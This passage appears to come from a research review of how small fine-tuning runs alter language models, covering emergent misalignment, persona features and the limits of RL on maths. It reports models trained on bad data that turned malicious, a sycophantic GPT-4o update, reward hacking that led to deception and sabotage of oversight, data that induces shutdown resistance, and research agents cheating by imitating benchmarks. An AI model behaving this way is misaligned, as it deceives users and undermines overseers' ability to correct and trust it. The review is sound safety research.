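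Repairs need careful adjustment. A different patch, applied to the medical model at full strength, cut its refusals to 13.5 percent and its exam score to 20.7. In another test, a repair method reduced a model's score on school maths to zero. Repairs can also raise refusals above their original level. With one patch, Llama-3.1-8B refused 96.7 percent of harmful requests after maths training, compared with 80.3 percent for the original model. This figure covers only harmful requests, so we cannot tell from it whether the model had also begun to refuse harmless ones.

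Han and Takahashi tested for that side effect. Their Safety Direction Adapter does the opposite of removing a refusal direction. It is a small add-on that strengthens safe behaviour using a safety direction extracted from the original chat model. It requires no training, and the same add-on can be used with many fine-tuned versions of that model.

The Llama relatives had lost 4.9 safety points on average, and the add-on raised their safety scores by 8.5 points, with little change in general ability or in refusals of harmless requests. Their average score across safety, cyber misuse, excessive refusal and general ability had fallen by 4.2 points, of which the add-on recovered 2.3. For the Qwen models, it recovered about 36 percent of the average loss, and safety gains came with a larger drop in general ability and a larger rise in needless refusals than for the Llama relatives. Han and Takahashi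 do not claim that the add-on withstands deliberate attack, and anyone who has the weights can remove it.

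## When does training on a narrow task change behaviour everywhere?

Some kinds of training make a model give harmful answers to people who asked for nothing harmful. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They trained a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. This differs from the loss of a model's refusals, which leads it to do harm when somebody asks for it.

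### The insecure-code experiment

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers paired about 6,000 requests for help with Python programs with code that contained security flaws, without warning the user. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on these pairs and then asked it about other things. The model praised dictators, recommended crimes and suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Some answers called for the eradication of humanity.

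Most of the model's answers were still normal. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6 percent of the time on a wider set of 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Many later studies use only the eight questions, so their rates probably overstate how often an ordinary user would see a misaligned answer.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control with nearly the same data, except that the users asked for the insecure code for a security class. The model trained on this data showed little of the broad misalignment, so the flawed code alone can't have caused it. The two datasets imply different things about the writer, who probably means harm when hiding flaws in a stranger's program but not when supplying flawed examples to a class.

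This control doesn't always work well. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the classroom version. Insecure code seems to affect models of this size only weakly, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Nature Asia lists a larger Qwen model, with 32 billion weights, among those affected in the original work, which *Nature* published in 2026.

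A model can develop emergent misalignment and still refuse harmful requests almost as often as before. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, and the model began to answer harmless questions in harmful ways. But they saw no strong change on StrongREJECT, a standard test made up of harmful requests. A developer who tests only refusals could miss the problem.

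### How widely it occurs

Wrong advice on almost any subject can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write good and bad answers to questions in eight fields, including health, law, maths and car maintenance. Training on the bad answers from any one field caused broad misalignment, while training on the good answers did not. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to spot when skimming the data.

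Training can cause misalignment even when only some of the answers are bad. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers, subtly wrong health advice was enough to cause mild misalignment when it made up a quarter of the training set, while insecure code had to make up three quarters.

Reinforcement learning can also produce the effect. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The grader supplied only scores, so the model had to find wrong answers itself and can't have copied a malicious tone from somebody else's writing.

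In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on 5,400 subtly harmful answers in each of three fields. They then asked each model the standard eight questions 30 times. The table shows how often another model judged the answers both coherent and misaligned.

| Model | Medical data | Legal data | Security data |
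|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

When they trained the same models on good answers in the same fields, the rate never exceeded 0.5 percent.

Fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment even when it trains very few parameters. Turner and colleagues (2025), whose work Wang and colleagues summarise, produced it with a rank-1 LoRA adapter on one of the model's weight matrices. They also produced it in models with only half a billion weights. In a model with 14 billion weights, 40 percent of answers were misaligned while 99 percent stayed coherent, so general confusion can't explain the result.

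Language models generated nearly all these training sets, and the evidence on human writing is mixed. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated misalignment-related patterns inside the models. They found stories about villains and domination, but training on these did not reliably misalign the models. When a language model rewrote the same content as questions and answers, training on it clearly shifted the models' behaviour.

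The question-and-answer format may matter more than who wrote the text. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used real answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the most upvoted ones caused it to a lesser degree. Good chemistry answers hardly suggest a malicious writer, so some of the effect probably comes from the model forgetting part of its earlier safety training.

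On the scale used here, a substantial change in propensities is usual after training on thousands of consistently bad answers. For narrow training in general, such a change is conditional on the data, because training on good answers about the same subjects mostly leaves the model's character unchanged.

### A character the model already knew

The leading explanation is that the model learns to play a character. During pretraining, it learns to predict text by all kinds of people, real and fictional, so it already has some internal representation of a malicious or sarcastic speaker before fine-tuning. Training on bad advice makes this representation more active, because the representation helps predict that advice. The model then also answers as this character on unrelated topics, such as dictators or ways of making money.

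Wang and colleagues looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into many separate features. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after harmful training. The feature that controlled misalignment best was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Boosting this feature made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. The character sometimes appeared in the reasoning models' private reasoning. For example, the phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the reasoning of one model that had learned to write insecure code.

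The feature also gave early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose noticeably when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four open models. When they boosted a single feature in Gemma 3 27B, 62 percent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 35 percent after training. Boosting randomly chosen features had almost no effect. But only about a fifth of the features they had picked as promising worked, and how much training had changed a feature did not predict how well it would work.

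If the model learns a character, data that display a character should have more effect than data that contain mistakes. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, compared the two on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They kept the users' questions the same and had a model answer them in an evil character. Training on these answers caused strong misalignment and hardly changed scores on a test of general knowledge, while training on wrong advice lowered those scores and caused almost no misalignment. The comparison only slightly favours the character explanation, because openly malicious answers teach malice much more directly than wrong advice does. It also conflicts with the other studies, in which wrong advice alone caused misalignment.

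### Removing the character during training

Nadaf carried out the most direct test, on Qwen2.5-14B. To find the character before any harmful training, Nadaf first ran the same response through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described a careful speaker. Because the response was identical, any difference in the activations reflected how the model represented the speaker.

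From many such differences, Nadaf extracted four main directions for each of four subjects. The sets for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical. Two random sets of four directions would overlap by only about 0.0008 (4/5,120), because the activations have 5,120 dimensions. The model apparently represents a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer in similar ways.

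Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, using the same subtraction that Arditi and colleagues used to suppress refusals. In a separate test, Nadaf added the directions to the original model, without any harmful training.

| Treatment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Training on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same training with the character directions removed | 0.0% |
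| The same training with random directions removed | 27.5% |
| No training, character directions added at five rising strengths | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |

Removing the directions prevents the effect and adding them produces it, which is strong evidence that they matter. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. It never gave bad advice in the field it was trained on, compared with 90 percent of the time normally. Nadaf measured both outcomes on the same scale of good and bad answers, so they could hardly have changed separately. The experiment may show only that a model can't learn to be a bad adviser if it can't represent one. Nobody has yet removed the broad effect in this way while keeping the narrow one.

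The timing of the removal also matters. When Nadaf removed the directions after the harmful training had finished, misalignment fell by only about a third. A similar-looking method can backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) that pushed a 7-billion-weight model away from the persona direction during training instead of removing that direction. Misalignment rose from 24 to 51 percent, apparently because the training compensated for the push.

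### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, not a switch to an evil character, and that it is strongest on inputs that resemble the training data.

To test this, they collected 822 prompts from real conversations, all of which a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. They passed each prompt through the original model and measured how far the resulting activations were from the average activations for the training prompts. Then they fine-tuned the model on harmful data and scored how evil its answer to each prompt was. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and evil score was −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer prompts always got more evil answers. In the original models, the correlation was −0.07.

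So one can partly predict where a model will misbehave before training it. The prediction would be less accurate for a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the noise. For each network, they reported the layer with the best correlation, although many other layers gave similar results.

The format of the training data mattered as much as its subject. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as small programs that returned the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as conversations. Changing only the format cut the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5 percent. They suggest that advice has more effect than code because it looks more like the test questions.

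They also found that the internal change differs between datasets. This change can be described as the direction that separates a misaligned model's activations from normal ones. In an Olmo model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). The cosine between the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned.

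These results fit better with a weaker version of the persona account, in which training might strengthen one of several bad characters and the model might adopt that character more readily when a prompt resembles the training data. They are hard to reconcile with a single evil character that takes over regardless of the training data. The weaker version would also explain why Li and colleagues saw no effect of distance in models whose system prompt instructed them to be evil, since that instruction applies equally to every prompt.

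Zhang and colleagues asked whether a model could learn the narrow task without the broad change. They found that, in most cases, misalignment rose as the training loss fell, meaning as the model got better at predicting its training examples. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules for how fast it learned, hoping that one would reach the same loss with less misalignment. None made a meaningful difference. This result comes from only one model and dataset, but it suggests that a developer who wants to avoid the side effect should look at the data before changing the training settings.

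### Birds, numbers and cheating

Training on data without harmful answers can also have odd effects. In a later experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on outdated names for birds, and it began to answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Woodruff (2025) produced misalignment by training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

One model can pass a trait to another through data that seem to contain no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for a particular animal, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers acquired the same preference. They called this subliminal learning, and misalignment can spread in the same way. Subliminal learning is a particular worry for distillation, because nobody could find the trait by reading the teacher's numbers.

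Misalignment can also come from reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by cheating, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning used for real products led to broader misalignment. Wang and colleagues found a milder effect in models that learned to cheat on real coding problems. These models scored zero on the study's main misalignment test, but they became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature was also more active in one of them.

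### Searching for surprising data

Until recently, researchers discovered such datasets by accident or built them laboriously, one at a time. In 2026 the research group Transluce automated the search for datasets that cause a chosen behaviour, read like ordinary training data and give a reader no reason to expect the effect (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*).

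In one of their methods, a language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets, then generates about 150 examples from each. The software trains a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the examples and scores the result. It keeps the best descriptions, and a language model makes small changes to them for the next round. The search produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving, threatening the user and speaking as if from the nineteenth century. One dataset consists of everyday questions with unremarkable answers, but a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

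Ye and colleagues counted a dataset if it raised the behaviour clearly above its normal rate, and many of the increases are modest. The final check used a better judge but the same stored answers as the search, so a dataset whose apparent effect was due to chance could still pass. Some datasets did not reproduce their effect when the researchers trained on them again. Still, 72 percent of the datasets had a detectable effect on all five other models they tried, which had up to 14 billion weights, and chance could not produce that result. Among the datasets that had fooled every automatic auditor, the figure was 53 percent.

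The researchers then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 of the datasets, choosing from the eight behaviours. The 21 who passed an attention check were right in 63 percent of trials, and a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right in 86 percent. Random guessing would have been right in 50 percent, because many datasets cause several of the behaviours and any of them counted as correct.

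GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over the researchers is smaller than it looks, because it often predicted that the trained model would become more likely to resist shutdown. About 67 percent of the datasets had that effect, so giving that answer every time would have beaten the researchers. If only the behaviour each dataset was designed to cause counts as correct, the researchers scored 21 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. By either measure, people are poor at predicting the effects of training on a dataset from reading it, and a capable model is considerably better.

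### Two cases in released products

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and applauded bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. But its scores looked good, users in a small trial seemed to like it, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy.

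This case shows that a small addition to what training rewards can change a model's tone in every conversation. It was not emergent misalignment in the original sense, because rewarding a model for users' approval gives it a fairly direct reason to flatter them.

Ye and colleagues describe a less predictable case from 2026, citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. Training data meant to teach the previous model, Opus 4.7, business skills also made it less honest, which was discovered only after release. Anthropic left that part of the training out of Opus 4.8. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, judges the newer model to be considerably more honest. But it did somewhat worse against prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model reads) and in other adversarial situations. The omitted training had also covered robustness against hostile agents,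 and thezvi thinks removing it probably caused the decline.

Neither company has published enough for outsiders to repeat the training with and without the suspect part. Both explanations are plausible, but engineers reached them by working back from a problem to its likely cause, and several other things may have changed at the same time.

### Training the good behaviour back in

A small amount of further training can remove emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that they had misaligned by training it on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps, on fewer than 200 examples, only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. When they used good health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, 0.5 percent were misaligned.

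The repair looked less complete on a wider set of tests, where every kind of bad behaviour declined but some had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Training on unrelated good data seems to suppress the spread of the narrow behaviour to other tasks more than the behaviour itself.

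Retraining may repair a model less quickly than it appears to. Rao and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. It recovered within about 40 safe examples and seemed to resist the second round of bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of bad training worked. The model may have learned to write long answers at least as much as to give safe ones. The study used mainly one model and one dataset, so it doesn't refute the result with GPT-4o, but anyone who reports a quick repair should first rule out such differences.

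A repaired model may also still be capable of the bad behaviour. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 malicious answers to prompts that began with a trigger phrase, mixed with 500 good answers to the same prompts without it. The models behaved almost normally unless the phrase appeared. Nadaf tried to edit the reckless character out of a misaligned model's weights, then injected it into the activations at increasing strengths. The edited model became misaligned at the same strength as the unedited one. A low rate of bad answers to ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that a repair has removed the behaviour.

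In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to design corrective training for ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about half an hour on one chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the benchmarks' own questions.

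Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the old score and a perfect one it closed. For each failure, they combined the scores from several tests with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. For example, a method that closes 64 percent of the gap on one test and 4 percent on another has an ordinary average of 34 percent but a geometric mean of √(0.64 × 0.04), or 16 percent. A method that makes no progress on one of the tests scores zero.

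For each of the ten failures, the best method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they almost always worked in longer conversations with an automated auditor. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that lowered scores for general knowledge, school maths or following instructions by more than the margin of error, so they could have missed smaller losses.

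They also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans had one attempt each and the agents could learn from roughly 150. The agents occasionally cheated, for instance by building training data that imitated a benchmark. The study's researchers detected and excluded such behaviour in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs.

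Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 design corrective training for an early version of Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples brought the model's alignment scores close to those of the version Anthropic released. Published training recipes for open models use hundreds or thousands of times as much data for this stage. But the scores cover only the ten failures the training was meant to fix, and the experience with Opus 4.7 showed that training can damage a behaviour nobody thought to test.

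## Can a small amount of training add capability?

The small training runs described so far mostly changed how models behave or what they refuse. Other equally small runs have sharply raised scores on hard maths tests, which looks more like new ability. In the best-known cases, researchers trained a model on 1,000 worked solutions, trained one on a single maths problem, or updated only 13 numbers.

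### A thousand worked solutions

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in maths, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and answer for each. They picked 1,000 of these for quality, difficulty and variety, mostly leaving out questions that two Qwen models could already solve. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 solutions took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

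| Test | Before | After | After, with longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (500 competition problems, many of them easier) | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (198 PhD-level science questions) | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

For the last column, the software added the word "Wait" when the model tried to stop thinking, and the model carried on.

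The AIME gain from training alone is seven problems out of 30, so the exact figure means little. The choice of examples also mattered a lot. The model scored 36.7 percent on AIME after training on 1,000 examples picked at random from the pool, and 26.7 percent, no better than before training, after 1,000 picked only for variety. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3 percent, about the same as the chosen 1,000. Yet only 53.6 percent of the chosen solutions reached the right answer.

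### One problem, two million attempts

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in maths. Training on the best single problem they tested raised the model's MATH500 score from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, the same score it reached with a set of 1,209 problems that included that one. The amount of training was still large, since each step used 128 copies of the problem with eight attempts at each, or about two million attempts in a run of 2,000 steps.

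Training on another problem, about wind pressure on a sail, worked almost as well. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, though the dataset gives 12.8. Before this training, the model answered 12.7 in 58 percent of its attempts and 12.8 in 6 percent, so it could already do nearly all of the calculation.

Suppose the model writes four solutions to this problem, ending in 12.7, 12.8, 13 and 4, and the checker accepts only 12.8. The rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. GRPO, the algorithm most of these studies use, compares each solution with its group:

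advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The standard deviation is 0.43, so the accepted solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Training makes the tokens of the accepted solution more likely and those of the others less likely. The effects on steps common to all four, such as setting up the equation, roughly cancel out. Over many groups, whatever occurs more often in accepted solutions becomes more common, whether that is careful arithmetic, checking, or simply finishing with a clear answer. This training uses only solutions the model wrote itself. If all four solutions get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the scores do not change the model.

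Much of what this model learned was to finish its answers. At first, only 60 percent of its MATH500 answers put a final result in the required box, and up to about 40 percent repeated themselves endlessly. After 60 steps of training on the sail problem, 97 percent had a boxed result and the score was 69.8 percent. The next 1,800 steps added only about four points. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any boxed result, right or wrong, the score still reached 65.0 percent. However, a second judge that ignored the box gave nearly the same scores as the original marking, both before and after training, so the gain was not just a result of how answers were marked.

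A prompt alone could produce much of the same improvement. Putting the sail problem and a solution before each question raised the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 51.0 to 75.4 percent, compared with 79.2 percent after training on that problem. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained far less from training. Its score rose from 40.8 percent to 45.8 percent with the sail problem and to 43.2 percent with all 1,209 problems.

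*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning on one carefully selected maths problem improved scores in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem that combined several subjects led to larger improvements.

### Thirteen numbers

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a method that trains far fewer numbers than the roughly 3 million in a rank-1 LoRA adapter. Each trained number controls the strength of a fixed pattern of changes, built from the model's own weights and some random numbers. Many parts of the network can share the same trained number.

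Reinforcement learning that adjusted only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on the school maths problems in GSM8K from 76 to 91 percent. The amount of training was ordinary, with four attempts at each of 7,500 problems, repeated three times. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters reached only 83 percent. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because supervised training also tries to reproduce the incidental wording of worked solutions, while the score used in reinforcement learning depends only on whether the answer is right.

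The starting score of 76 percent is doubtful. A table in the same paper lists the model at 88.2 percent before this training, a figure from another group's evaluation, which would shrink the gain to less than four points. Harder tests give better evidence. Across six maths tests, including GSM8K, the average rose from 40.3 percent to 50.1 percent when training changed 13 numbers and to 53.2 percent when it changed 196, compared with 55.2 percent when it could change every weight. The 40.3 and 55.2 percent figures also come from the other group, so the comparison is approximate, but a gain of about ten points is hard to dismiss.

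### Rewards that carry no information

If such small updates can raise scores so much, the model may already have had the ability. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by replacing correct rewards with progressively worse ones. The table shows how much Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH500 from a starting score of 49.4 percent.

| What earned a reward | Gain (points) |
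|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, like a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards can strengthen habits that are already strong, even though they favour no behaviour over another. Shao and colleagues point to a limit in GRPO on how far an update can move the probability of a token. If the limit is 20 percent in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08 and a floor of 0.72. Since no probability can exceed 1, the limit never stops this token's probability from rising, but it sometimes stops it from falling.

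One such habit in this model is writing computer code as part of its reasoning, even though nothing runs the code. It did this in 65 percent of its answers, and it was right 60.9 percent of the time with code and 28.0 percent without. These figures reproduce its starting score:

0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4

Random training raised the share of answers with code to over 90 percent. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, a 90 percent share would have given a score of 57.6, but the trained model scored about 71. Using code more often therefore probably explains less than half of the gain.

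The model may also have recalled test problems it had seen before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to contaminated data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the parts of Qwen models that trigger memorised answers. The *Spurious Rewards* results fit this explanation. Random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but no reward other than the correct one added more than 4.5 points on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model. Recall can't explain all the gains, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also reports large gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems.

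The same bad rewards mostly had no effect on Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found two kinds of task on which they did help a Llama model, so the model family alone doesn't explain the difference.

### More attempts for the original model

Another way to look for hidden ability is to let the original model try each problem many times. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* for models trained with correct rewards in maths, programming and visual reasoning. They counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right, a measure called pass@k.

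For example, suppose a model solves problem A on 10 percent of its attempts and problem B on 2 percent. Training raises A to 90 percent and cuts B to zero. The average score with one attempt rises from 6 to 45 percent. With 256 attempts, though, the original model almost certainly solves both (its chance of solving B at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4 percent), while the trained model solves only A.

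Real models behaved much like this. The trained models were ahead on the first attempt, but the original models caught up and passed them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a 32-billion-weight original was about 9 points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25.

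In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) reproduced most of the gain from training by changing about 4 percent of the original model's tokens. They ran an original Qwen3-4B model alongside its trained version. The original wrote the answer, but wherever the two differed on the next token, they used the trained model's token. This raised the score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 18.4 percent, close to the trained model's 19.3 percent.

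Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35 percent of the gain alone. But inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices. The original model could do most of the reasoning but needed help at certain points, and each token borrowed from the trained model influenced everything it wrote afterwards. It seems fair to call this elicitation, as long as the term isn't taken to imply that a clever prompt would have worked as well.

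### When better steps add up to a new ability

Yue and colleagues leave open whether longer training could enable a model to solve problems that the original model could not. Others argue that reinforcement learning can do this. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that it makes simple skills reliable enough for the model to combine into solutions it could not produce before.

A small amount of training could plausibly let a model solve long problems that were practically out of reach, just by making it more reliable at steps it can already do. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60 percent of the time. It solves the whole problem on 0.6²⁰ of its attempts, or about 1 in 27,000. Even with 256 attempts, its chance of solving the problem at least once is below 1 percent. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95 percent, the model succeeds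 on 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, of its attempts.

Training directly on such problems would fail at first because the model would almost never earn a reward. It would have to start with shorter problems and work up to longer ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, meaning a planned sequence of training problems, can overcome the limits of the original model.

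The disagreement is therefore partly about how many attempts the original model should get. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with an astronomical number, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. A few hundred is a reasonable limit, and by that standard short runs on a few thousand maths problems have mostly made existing abilities more reliable. It would be a mistake to assume the same of much longer training. (Reinforcement learning on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 comes later.)

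### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, the weaker model, or student, trains on solutions from a stronger teacher, so it doesn't have to find them itself. Suppose a problem needs an unusual step that the student takes once in 10,000 attempts. In reinforcement learning with eight attempts per problem, fewer than one group of eight in a thousand would include that step. A single solution from the teacher includes it, and training on that solution pushes the student towards the right token at every point.

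Yue and colleagues found that distillation extended the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved considerably more problems than the original model, no matter how many attempts each was given. But DeepSeek trained its distilled models on about 800,000 examples, so this is weak evidence of what 1,000 can do.

The evidence that *s1* added new ability is weaker. Muennighoff and colleagues gave the original model up to 64 attempts at each problem and took its most common answer, and it still did not match *s1*. However, a majority vote misses problems that a model solves only occasionally, which pass@k would count. They favour elicitation, arguing that the model had already seen a great deal of reasoning in pretraining and that the 1,000 examples merely activated it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion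 from this result.

Nearly half of the answers in the training set were wrong, so the student can hardly have learned much correct maths from them, but it could still have learned to work at length, try another approach and check the result. Distillation can teach this way of working quickly because every example demonstrates it over thousands of tokens. With longer thinking, the student scored 56.7 percent on AIME 2024, close to its teacher's 60.0 percent.

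### Habits and facts

A habit such as checking one's work is useful for almost any problem, so a model can learn it from a few examples and apply it widely. But learning the boiling point of one compound doesn't reveal the melting point of another, so each fact generally has to appear in the model's training data, often in several forms.

The results of *s1* fit this distinction. Training raised its score by 23 points on AIME but by only 8 on GPQA, where specialist knowledge matters more. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, trained on 800 times as many examples, reached 72.6 percent on AIME and 62.1 percent on GPQA, so even that much extra data closed little of the gap in science. The comparison is only suggestive, because GPQA also tests reasoning and scores on it may be harder to raise for other reasons.

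TinyLoRA allows a stricter argument. Its 26 bytes can store about 26 letters of text, far too few for a list of formulas, so any maths the model used after training must already have been in its weights. Morris and colleagues theorise that training only has to change the style of the model's answers, for example by making them longer.

Gains in subjects the training didn't cover support the same conclusion. When Wang and colleagues trained their small model on a single geometry problem, its score on the easier set of ARC's school science questions rose from 48.0 to 55.8 percent, although the problem taught it no science. Training it instead on all 1,209 maths problems lowered the score to 42.2 percent.

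These experiments show that a little training can teach a model habits, but they don't measure how much data it needs to learn new facts. The clearest related evidence is the Thinking Machines finding that small adapters perform worse than full fine-tuning once a dataset exceeds their capacity. A company that wants a model to use a new body of law will therefore probably need far more than 1,000 examples, or need to supply the texts in the prompt.

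### Why the same data helps one model and not another

Mao and colleagues studied this using OLMo-2, a 7-billion-weight model whose developers published copies saved at many stages of its training. Two of these copies each scored 3.5 percent on arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run of one scored 8.5 percent and the best run of the other scored 55 percent.

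Early in pretraining, even correct rewards barely helped. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones had little effect. Once the developers began the final phase, which used selected, high-quality data, random rewards could also produce large gains.

In a further experiment, the researchers compared a copy from the end of ordinary pretraining with one that had gone 5 billion tokens into the final phase, about 0.1 percent more data. They trained each copy 16 times on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. On answers written by the earlier copy, that copy's best run rose from 2.5 to 9.5 percent, and the later copy's best run rose from 13.5 to 80.0 percent. The average gains were only 0.6 and 4.5 points, so the jump to 80.0 percent owes a lot to luck. But because the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the models.

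The reliance on best runs may also explain why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit from random rewards in OLMo-2, though they used different problems.

How much a model learns also depends on how often it already succeeds. A model that is right 30 percent of the time gets at least one reward in 94 percent of groups of eight attempts at a problem. A model that is right 1 percent of the time gets at least one in 8 percent of groups, so it learns far less from the same problem. A model that always succeeds learns nothing from the scores.

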